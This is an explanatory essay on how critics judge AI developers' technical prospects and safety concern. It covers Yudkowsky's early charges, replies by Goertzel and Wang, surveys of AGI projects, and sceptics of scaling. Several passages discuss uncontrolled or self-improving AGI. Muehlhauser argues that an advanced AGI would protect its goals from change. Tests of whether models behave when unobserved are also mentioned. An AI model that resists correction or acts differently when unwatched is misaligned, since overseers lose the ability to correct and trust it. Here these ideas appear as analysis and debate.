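# How outside observers judge AI developers' technical prospects and concern for safety

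## The developers, their observers and the two charges

AI developers are organisations that train advanced general-purpose AI systems, which can write, program, reason and carry out tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Several of them hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Some also aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. For almost two decades, critics have charged that such projects are unlikely to succeed and that the people running them care too little about safety. Most of these critics are outside observers, meaning researchers, rating groups, journalists and former employees who judge a developer without answering to it.

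### What the developers say they are building

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used more than one definition of AGI. Its 2018 Charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while the later essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes systems "generally smarter than humans". A good deal of valuable work is physical, so a program that reasoned better than any person but could not do physical work might meet the second definition but not the first. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), set out a more concrete current plan with three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth.

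Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes them in *Making AI systems you can rely on* as "reliable, interpretable, and steerable", which means roughly that people can depend on them, inspect their workings and direct them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a country of geniuses inside a data centre and thinks it may be the worst national security threat in a century, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Country of geniuses in a data center*. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, writes that AI will "ultimately" become AGI. On the day in August 2026 when he handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff that AGI was close at hand, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

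In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises superintelligence for each person. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, called this a more domestic vision than its rivals', with an assistant that is in the room while its owner sleeps, lifts weights and bakes. "Superintelligence" is used loosely here, since planning a child's recipes takes far less ability than outdoing the best humans at nearly everything. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 "to build a good AGI" (Fortune, 2023). His rocket company SpaceX took it over in February 2026, when, according to Fortune (2026), he described the joint mission as making "a sentient sun". The renamed company, SpaceXAI, describes its mission more modestly in *Understand the Universe*, as making AI tools that help researchers.

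### The observers

Theorists of AI risk reason about what a very capable system would do and whether anyone could control it. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made an early version of both charges in blog posts in 2008. These theorists mostly assume that somebody can build AGI but doubt that anybody can make it safe. Sceptics of current methods expect that training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and then on tasks will fall short of AGI, and many of them regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction or as marketing. A theorist and a sceptic can therefore both think the same company is likely to fail, even though they disagree about almost everything else.

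Rating groups grade developers using documents and company replies, as the Future of Life Institute does in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Journalists often work from texts too. Euronews (2026) compared OpenAI's 2018 Charter with its 2026 principles, and Gioino (2026), at Fortune, reported that OpenAI had removed the safety language from its mission statement.

Former staff have the great advantage of having seen a developer from the inside, but some leave in order to compete with it. Anthropic began that way. Fortune reports that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other OpenAI employees left partly because they thought the company put too much emphasis on products over safety. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he had left an employer whose leadership he felt was not taking these issues seriously. Observers now make much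 the same criticism of Anthropic.

### Two charges, one claim

Together, the charges claim that every developer is unlikely to succeed, insufficiently concerned with safety, or both. This is equivalent to saying that no developer is both likely to succeed and concerned enough, or that any developer likely to succeed is not concerned enough. The last version can easily be misread as saying that carelessness helps companies succeed. It would be true if carelessness did help, but also if the careful companies had all run out of money through bad luck.

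Since the claim covers every developer, one exception refutes it. OpenAI described such an exception in its Charter, where it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Anyone who accepts the claim today has to think that no rival currently qualifies for that help. OpenAI also put a number on "likely", which critics rarely do.

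The word "succeed" can refer to a developer's capability prospects, meaning how likely it is to build the advanced system it aims for, or to its alignment prospects, meaning how likely it is to make that system safe and controllable. Strictly, alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne treat safety and alignment as two efforts that people often combine. A system can have one without the other. A misaligned system might do no harm if it is contained well enough, while an obedient one could do a lot of harm for a user who wanted to hurt people.

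Anyone worried about disaster should be reassured if a developer is unlikely to build AGI, but very worried if it is unlikely to control an AGI it does build. As a hypothetical example, a developer with a 60% chance of building AGI and a 50% chance of controlling it if built has a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) of ending up with a safe AGI and a 30% chance of ending up with an uncontrolled one. For a second developer with only a 4% chance of building AGI and the same 50% chance of controlling it, both figures fall to 2%. Both developers are "unlikely to succeed" at building safe AGI, but only the first is a serious worry.

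People also disagree widely about how safe AI must be to count as aligned. Yudkowsky sets a very low standard in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the site of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He would accept an AGI that did one decisive piece of engineering with less than even odds of killing over a billion people, without requiring proof or a perfect match with human values. He thinks the field is not on course to achieve even that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writing for the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, wants high confidence that superintelligence is aligned and doubts that it is only a year or two off. A one-in-five chance of catastrophe would therefore meet Yudkowsky's standard but not Amodei's or Lifland's.

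"Concerned" is an even looser term. It may mean stated belief (what people at a developer say they think about the danger), priority (what the developer gives staff and money to), or conduct (what the developer does when safety conflicts with its other goals). A company can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Its founders may talk about extinction while its safety team waits for computing time, or it may fund a large safety team and then overrule it the week before a launch.

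"Insufficiently" also needs a standard, and many disputes about Anthropic depend on which standard the speaker has in mind. A developer may look careful compared with its rivals but not compared with the danger. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's best standard "woefully inadequate". *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an entry in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes Anthropic's good reputation to observers "grading on a curve". As part of his reply, Amodei argues that a careful company near the front makes its rivals more careful, because recruits and customers start to ask them for the same practices. If he is right, comparing such a company with its rivals understates what it contributes, but this leaves open whether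 the whole field would then be careful enough.

### Four invented developers

For now, "succeed" means building AGI, and "concerned" refers to how a developer behaves. Four imaginary companies cover the possible combinations. Ashdown has leading models and holds back a release when its tests go badly. Brill has equally good models but releases them even when tests go badly. Corley is careful but has only eleven staff and very few computers. Dunmore is as poorly resourced as Corley and releases its models whatever the test results.

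| Developer | Likely to build AGI | Careful in conduct | Charges that apply | Refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashdown | Yes | Yes | Neither | Yes |
| Brill | Yes | No | Too little concern | No |
| Corley | No | Yes | Poor prospects | No |
| Dunmore | No | No | Both | No |

Only Ashdown refutes the claim. Corley does not, because the claim allows for careful developers with poor technical prospects, though people may mistakenly cite a small, conscientious laboratory like Corley as a counterexample. The "or" has to be inclusive because a company can be both bad at building AI and careless with it, as Dunmore is.

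If "succeed" refers to alignment prospects, Ashdown's position weakens. Holding back a bad release shows care, but it doesn't give Ashdown a way to control something smarter than its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without catastrophe. If they are right, the charge of poor prospects applies to every developer, and the joint claim holds however conscientious anyone is. They also make the charge of carelessness, saying that companies at today's level of seriousness would mishandle even a solvable problem. At Brill, the two charges are connected. Its models are excellent, but its chance of controlling an AGI is poor, in part because it skips the slow work of checking them. An observer who lists Brill's carelessness and poor prospects as separate faults is therefore partly counting the same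 thing twice.

Changing the meaning of "concerned" matters just as much. Suppose Brill's chief executive gives heartfelt speeches about the end of the world. Under the stated-belief meaning, those speeches alone make Brill concerned as well as capable, which refutes the claim.

The claim has six versions, because success has two meanings and concern has three. The version that pairs capability with stated belief is the easiest to refute, and the version that pairs alignment with conduct is probably the hardest. A critic who switches between versions cannot be refuted, because they can always fault a weak developer for its models, a strong one for its conduct, or a strong and careful one for not having solved alignment.

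### What evidence could bear on each meaning

The most visible evidence about AI developers concerns their capability prospects: test scores, computing power, money and whether products arrive on time. Nolan reported that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and that senior researchers had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. This was evidence about Google's capability prospects but not about how careful it was, since a model can be late because it is weak or because someone insisted on more testing. Test scores are limited evidence even of capability prospects, because they measure the system a developer has now, while sceptics of current methods are making a claim about how far those methods can go.

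The useful evidence about alignment prospects is experimental, such as whether a model follows its instructions when it has reason to think nobody is checking, or whether researchers can read its aims from its internal workings. All such tests use existing systems, but the question is about a stronger one. Altman and Pachocki call alignment "a hard research problem" and expect to need help from AI systems to make enough progress on it. An observer judging OpenAI's alignment prospects therefore has to judge AI systems that OpenAI has not finished building.

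Stated belief is the easiest thing to document, through essays, interviews, surveys and open letters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Amodei's warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reported that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The letter is evidence of what the signatories believe, but they do not decide when their employers train the next model. Official company wording is weaker evidence than Amodei's warning or the letter. Gioino found no mention of safety in OpenAI's new mission statement, yet two months later Altman's *Our principles* (2026) committed the company to "great work on technical alignment" and to preventing catastrophic harm. Reading only one of those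 documents would give the wrong idea of what OpenAI says.

Sincere worry about AI still does not show that a developer acts carefully. Expressing worry can be good for business, and Quartz read Amodei's essay partly as "a positioning statement" for the company that worries out loud. But even a sincerely worried developer may join the race, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous and that others will build it regardless may conclude that the responsible course is to build it first or build it better. Amodei reasons somewhat like this. He writes that authoritarian states must not get there first, that he believes safe AI is possible, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zuckerberg finds this baffling and asks why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. It is fair to ask a competitor this, but the question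 assumes that staying out would prevent the outcome, which the people he is criticizing deny.

The priority a developer gives safety shows in headcounts, budgets and shares of computing power. Developers hold most of these figures, and the categories are hard to separate, since work that makes a model follow instructions is both alignment research and product development. A change in the figures can be more informative than the totals. Under StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter picked out Anthropic's transfer of a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. Even in that case, the number of researchers matters less than whether the move lasts and what they do next.

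To judge a developer's conduct, an observer needs cases where safety required a sacrifice. Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some have included a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or release at a stated level of danger. Outsiders can compare these promises with what the developer later does, but they learn little until a test comes out badly or a deadline gets close. Voluntary delays can also provide such cases. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a real sacrifice if Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in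 November, which outsiders are badly placed to know. Mowshowitz says of Anthropic's general record that it sometimes does the right thing when this means giving something up and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

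## The first version of the charges: small AGI projects before 2020

In 2008, when Yudkowsky made both charges, a small, rather obscure group of people was trying to build AGI. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet. Most AI researchers worked on narrow AI, programs for one kind of task such as chess or translation, and the few who aimed at general intelligence had only recently begun holding their own conferences. Yudkowsky had met a fair number of them and once planned to build an AGI himself.

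### Why he expected the projects to fail

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, describes meeting the head of a funded AGI project at a major corporation. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and lots of computing power. Over lunch, Yudkowsky learned that he was a creationist. Yudkowsky thought that someone who rejected evolution on biblical grounds could not understand minds well enough to build one. He concluded that nobody had to pass any test before starting an AGI project.

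He did not think AGI researchers were stupid. He ranked them above the average attendee of a mainstream AI conference, but below the leading figures of mainstream AI, such as John McCarthy and Google's Peter Norvig. His explanation was a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who enters or stays in a group:

1. AGI is much harder than it looks.
2. The ablest researchers notice this, as McCarthy eventually did, and turn to problems they can solve.
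3. Nobody stops less able people from starting AGI projects.
4. The people who run AGI projects are therefore mostly people who have underestimated the problem.
5. People who underestimate a problem this badly are unlikely to solve it.

This, he wrote, was why he did not panic when yet another project promised general intelligence in five years.

The evidence is thin. The case of one creationist shows that an unsuitable person could get funding, but not how common such people were. Yudkowsky ranked researchers by his own impression of how they talked and wrote, and he added that only readers of a sufficient level could see the difference. Anyone who disagrees with the ranking therefore looks unqualified to judge it. He allowed exceptions, such as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

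Even so, Yudkowsky thought these researchers might produce AGI as a group. He considered them harmless individually but feared that they could learn from each other's partial successes until something worked. They would then have about as much control over the result as evolution had over the human mind. A field can have good prospects even when each project in it has poor ones. If a hundred projects each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

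### Why he thought builders did not feel the danger

Two days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky accused AGI builders of not taking the danger to heart. Most of the post is about his own past. In late 2002 he looked back at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have been fatal. He had constructed careful arguments for going ahead at full speed and had even claimed to allow for a fundamental mistake. But the possibility that everyone might actually die had never felt real to him, much as teenagers who skip their seat belts know about car accidents without quite believing in them. He then extended the diagnosis to other builders:

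1. People are moved by dangers that feel real to them.
2. AGI builders can easily picture a rival in the headlines or their own company running out of money.
3. They cannot picture their own mistake killing everyone in the same way.
4. When safety work would cost them time, they will therefore choose speed.

Apart from his own history, his evidence was what AGI builders told him when he brought up Friendly AI, his term for AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. They said that if they slowed down to work on safety, projects with no concern for it would beat them. He also thought the field's culture made it embarrassing to stop, since a researcher who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost status at once. He admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking.

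That admission matters because someone terrified of a disaster might give the same answer. A commenter under the post gave a more technical reason for not finishing the safety work first. One reply addresses him as Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later. He thought that people who tried to solve Friendly AI without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that waited for it would probably not be first. The reply was that there is no point in arriving sooner with a plan that doesn't lead to a good outcome. That fairly answers the worry about coming second, but it doesn't show that anyone can work out safety without a design to study.

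Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 participants at the March 2009 AGI conference, providing some evidence about the wider group. They asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an AGI passed the Turing test by conversing well enough to pass as a human. Respondents gave separate answers for an AGI built by an open-source project, the US military and a private company. Four put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research, but Goertzel and colleagues do not say whether those four were among them. The AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule* for 2009 lists a talk called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All" and a panel on "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves itself beyond human control.

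At least part of the field, then, was discussing disaster. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had a different impression. In a 2011 phone call, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) wrote up, he said that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". But he also recalled Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, telling a conference that AI developers really should listen to Yudkowsky. This evidence also comes from personal encounters, and it is mixed.

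Yudkowsky complained that builders did not feel a danger they might well admit in theory. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 60% and then goes back to building AGI fits that description well, so surveys and conference programmes cannot settle the charge. Evidence against it would have to come from how builders act.

### Two builders answer

Ben Goertzel, who led the survey of conference participants, also ran OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. He knew his critics well, since Yudkowsky's institute (then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI) had helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and had given him the title of director of research. In 2010, commenters on his blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He answered in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, which is also on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies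 (IEET) site.

The Scary Idea, as Goertzel put it, is that anyone who advances towards AGI without a design they can prove harmless will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He had not found a clear written argument for this, so he assembled one from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift into having no respect for them.
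- Beyond a certain level of intelligence, an AGI would be fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people could do little to stop it.
- If its makers had not proved it friendly beforehand, the result would probably not respect humanity's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from these claims, and he found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. But he thought human values were robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He expected progress toward human-level AGI to be fairly gradual, and he thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely before a system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He had no strong view on how a self-improving AGI would then treat people, and he thought researchers would learn this mainly by experimenting on early systems.

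He also doubted that anyone could ever supply the proof. Physicists revise their theories, nobody knows how to define "safety" as a precise mathematical goal, and he suspected that any intelligence running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. He proposed instead to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide what to do next, which might include a pause. He also saw harm in waiting, because people were dying of diseases that AGI might help cure.

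This is a good answer to the accusation that builders had never faced the danger, since Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity and disputed the odds. He is less convincing on the race, where he wrote that technological progress would continue whatever he did with his own career. Yudkowsky had been hearing something close to that from builders for years. Goertzel's plan also needs someone with the power to halt every project if the early results look bad, and he did not say who.

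Pei Wang of Temple University, who led an AGI project called NARS, raised more radical objections. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), he and Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, debated for two weeks whether researchers should speed up work on AI safety and slow down work on AI capabilities. Muehlhauser thought they should. Wang thought the proposal assumed a speculative kind of AGI that nobody would ever build, and that only actual AI research could show which kinds were possible. He wrote that banning research over imaginary risks would damage humanity no less than risky research would. He added that Friendly AI had serious theoretical problems, but that the AGI community had never bothered to criticise it.

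His most interesting objection was that an AI's friendliness would depend mainly on its education rather than its design. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. A system that adapts this way keeps deriving new goals from its experience, so its designers cannot fix its aims in advance, just as parents cannot choose to have only babies who will never become criminals. Even a system with good goals could do damage in a new situation out of ignorance. Wang thought that learning to build an AGI had to come first, because nobody can work out how to educate one without knowing how it works.

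Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AGI would have a reason to protect its ultimate goals from change, because it would be less likely to achieve a goal it no longer had. He conceded that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time, but said that some of the work, such as finding out what people actually want, did not require an AGI. He also asked whether scientists should try to make bird flu deadlier on the grounds that safety needs more research. Wang answered that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to justify asking others to slow down.

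One reader replied to Wang that if designers cannot guarantee safety, that may be a reason not to spend money on designing safe AI, but it is not a reason to keep working on capabilities. It is arguably a reason to stop, since people are often bad at raising children. Another reader objected that most children grow up to be ordinary adults rather than tyrants, and a third wondered how dangerous an ordinary adult would be with superhuman power. The first reader's argument seems stronger to me, because builders need to be more cautious when they expect to have less control.

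Wang and Goertzel both said that safety mattered, so the charge that they were unconcerned is wrong if it refers to their stated beliefs. But neither would meet the rule Yudkowsky had adopted for himself, not to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

### Counting the projects

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to survey every active AGI project instead of relying on encounters with developers. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45. Corporate projects tended to state the goal of benefiting humanity and were more likely to be active on safety than academic projects, which tended to state the goal of advancing knowledge.

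In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the exercise with a wider search, which included the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 72 projects with some visible activity between 2018 and 2020. They used only public documents, such as research papers, project websites and news articles, and searched mainly in English. Private companies ran 39 of the projects and academic institutions 15. Nonprofits and publicly traded companies had six each, governments had three, and seven had no institution behind them. These figures add up to 76 because four projects belonged to two kinds of institution.

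Fitzgerald and colleagues then gave each project one of four labels for its engagement with safety. They also relabelled Baum's original projects from 2017 and added others from that year that he had missed.

| Engagement with AGI safety | Baum's 2017 projects, relabelled | All known 2017 projects | 2020 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active: dedicated safety work | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate: acknowledges the issue but has no dedicated work | 4 | 11 | 12 |
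| Dismissive: argues that the concern is misguided | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified: too little public information to judge | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 45 | 70 | 72 |

Only a quarter of the 2020 projects had dedicated safety work that an outsider could find. Fitzgerald and colleagues call the data "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect of safety", though they accept that some projects may have worked on it privately. The strength of this evidence depends on the 38 projects with too little information to classify. If all of them ignored safety, then 42 of the 72 projects (58%) ignored or dismissed it. If none of them did, the figure is four (6%). Most of the 38 probably did very little, since people who do safety research usually want to publish it. But 53 of the 72 projects had roughly fifteen full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby, for which the lack of a safety page is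 not a serious failing.

Companies and universities differed less in their engagement with safety than the summaries of these surveys suggest. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues labelled 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects (45%) as active or moderate, compared with five of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). If one more of the academic projects had been labelled this way, the academic share would have been 46%, slightly above the corporate share. The contrast may have been sharper in Baum's original sample, which contained far fewer small companies. Most of the projects added by the later search were small private firms, and many of these said nothing about safety.

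If the difference is real, the projects' goals probably explain some of it. Eleven of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals engaged with safety, against four of the 11 with purely intellectual goals. People who want AGI to change the world have a reason to think about how it might make the world worse, while people who want to understand intelligence may regard the consequences as outside their field. Companies also have more reason to advertise good intentions, which a survey of public documents will pick up. Only three projects stated profit as a goal, although 45 projects were at least partly corporate.

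Fitzgerald and colleagues counted OpenCog and NARS, the projects of Yudkowsky's two opponents, among the 30 that were active or moderate on safety. A project could be rated moderate just for acknowledging the issue, a much easier test than the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

### The charges in hindsight

The charge of poor prospects was correct for the typical AGI project. No project of that period delivered general intelligence in five years, and 12 of the 45 projects Baum identified were inactive by 2020. Yudkowsky's remark that anyone could start an AGI project was also correct. Besides the 72 projects they identified, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 that described themselves as working on AGI or something close to it but showed little or no sign of doing so.

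His explanation has held up less well. AGI research clearly attracted people who thought the problem was easier than their colleagues did. Goertzel and colleagues cite a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, in which 41% said computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague, only 2% of attendees said "never" and 37% expected it within ten years, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). The polls asked different questions, and the field progressed in the twelve years between them, but the gap is very large.

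Yudkowsky's argument also depended on the optimists being wrong, and later events have made them look much more credible. Legg had long given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent mainstream AI researchers, used to think this "pretty crazy". Both changed their minds in 2023. The most able researchers may well have avoided AGI, as Yudkowsky said, but some of them had overestimated its difficulty.

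The AGI specialists also underestimated how much money would help. When Goertzel and colleagues asked what $100 billion a year would do for the field, most respondents expected no great benefit, and many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. Large language models later depended heavily on spending on computing power, and much of the groundwork for them came from outside the AGI community. Even in 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless they explicitly aimed at AGI. They therefore excluded Google Brain as a narrow AI group, although its researchers had helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A commenter named James came closer under Yudkowsky's first post in 2008, when he suspected that AGI would grow out of small,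 continuous improvements to commercial services such as Google's search engine, without any precise theory.

Yudkowsky warned in his 2008 post that if a breakthrough filled the field with "Norvig-class minds", nobody could judge how well future researchers would understand Friendly AI from the researchers of 2008. Deep learning was such a breakthrough, so anyone who uses the post to argue that today's leading developers are too mediocre to succeed is applying it to people it explicitly excluded. His fear of what researchers would do as a group has proved more accurate than his low opinion of them as individuals, since they did build on each other's partial successes and did arrive at powerful systems without a theory of how to control them.

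### Founders who cited the danger

The developers accused of unconcern had not felt the risk of AGI, but the companies that came to lead the field began with people who talked about it openly. Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The following year Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*, and said he thought human extinction would probably happen eventually. When Google bought DeepMind for about $500 million, it agreed to set up a safety and ethics review board. TIME reports that Legg led DeepMind's technical safety team from the start and raised the risks of AGI with job applicants, partly to see how they would react.

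OpenAI's founders had similar worries. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit, a structure it later changed. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety.

Judged by stated beliefs, these histories refute the claim that nobody who builds AGI takes the danger seriously. But they fit the other half of Yudkowsky's diagnosis well. Builders told him in 2008 that if they held back, someone more careless would win. Founders who shared his fears could use the same reasoning to justify starting a company, and each new company gave the other founders another rival to worry about.

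Dario Amodei had been arguing about these questions for a decade before he co-founded Anthropic. On the 2011 call, Tallinn compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei said he understood wanting to be conservative about dangerous possibilities, but found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. He said a company like Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's picture of intelligent systems, and the actions people associated with defusing the bomb might be the ones most likely to set it off. In October 2013 he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy, according to a MIRI post that Brent (2014) forwarded to a mailing list.

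## Whether the developers can build general AI

Yudkowsky's early criticism was about small projects with little money and no agreed method, whereas the leading developers of 2026 have vast amounts of money and largely share a method. They first train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, code and images, a stage called pretraining. They then refine it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This produces a large language model that can reason at length before it answers, use software and work as an agent. Technical critics argue that this method will not reach AGI, however much computing power the developers use.

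### What the sceptics claim

This charge is stronger than the claims that AGI is far off or that the companies will run out of money. Someone could believe AGI is far off and still expect today's method to get there in 2050. If OpenAI went bankrupt, somebody would buy its data centres, and the method would work as well or as badly as before. People can also reject the method and still expect AGI soon. In 2025, François Chollet, whose argument appears below, cut his estimate from about ten years to about five because he thought researchers were finding the missing ideas.

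The claim also needs a fixed definition of "current methods", because developers keep adding to them. They have added reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, then software tools, then notes that a model keeps for itself during long jobs. The sceptics could never be proved wrong if every addition counted as a new method, or proved right if none ever did. Here "current methods" covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and ordinary tools, but not a fundamentally different kind of network or learning.

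The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, surveyed 475 people for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published in March 2025. Of the respondents, 67% were academics and 53% were in North America. 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

That is a large majority, but the respondents were volunteers, and few academics can afford to run scaling experiments. The wording is also loose enough that a respondent who took "scaling up" to mean only bigger models could answer "very unlikely" and still expect OpenAI to reach AGI by adding one more idea. The answers predate every result discussed below.

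### Four arguments for doubt

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent over a decade at Meta, has the most developed alternative. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* and his later talks make roughly this argument:

1. Acting sensibly requires a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen if one does this or that.
2. People and animals build theirs mostly by watching and acting, and text records only a small part of what they learn.
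3. A system that learns to predict words therefore learns how people describe the world, and only indirectly how the world behaves.
4. Predicting video pixel by pixel doesn't solve this, because most of the detail, such as the exact movement of leaves, is both unpredictable and irrelevant.
5. Human-level AI therefore needs a different design, one that predicts abstract features of a situation and plans with them.

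The third step is the most doubtful, since learning something indirectly may be good enough. LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If each word a model writes has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which is 37% for a 1,000-word answer when *e* is 0.1%. This assumes that a model cannot detect and correct a mistake. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which works on world models, so he now competes with the developers he criticizes.

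The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a different argument since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He holds that neural networks generalise well to cases that resemble their training data and badly to cases that don't, and that more data can reduce the number of unfamiliar cases but not eliminate them. In his view, such systems will therefore keep failing unpredictably, while anything worth calling AGI has to be dependable. His remedy is to combine neural networks with symbolic software, which applies explicit rules. In 2025 he argued that the best new models partly vindicated him, because a language model that writes and runs a program is already such a hybrid. If so, the companies are already building what he recommends, and his theory no longer gives much reason to expect them to fail.

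Chollet, a software engineer who spent years at Google, distinguishes intelligence from skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. Enough training data can make a system skilled at almost any task, so a high score on a familiar kind of task is poor evidence of intelligence. AGI would have to handle tasks that neither it nor its makers had foreseen, and Chollet thought language models mostly reapplied stored patterns. He designed the ARC puzzles to test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids being transformed, and the solver has to work out the rule.

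François Chollet has since partly changed his view. When OpenAI's o3 model did very well on the first ARC puzzles in December 2024, he accepted that it could adapt to new tasks but denied that it was AGI. He proposed a good test for AGI, which is that nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues mainly that a technology changes the economy only after companies turn it into products, people adopt the products and organisations rearrange their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because they had to be redesigned first, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences. The two are often listed among people who think current methods will fail, but all of this could be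 true even if a developer had AGI tomorrow. It is an argument about AGI only if AGI is defined economically, as in OpenAI's Charter. Their one premise directly about capability is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score, and so overstate how useful a model is.

### How long a task the models can finish

The most widely quoted measure of progress is the time horizon, developed by the nonprofit evaluator METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

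p = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

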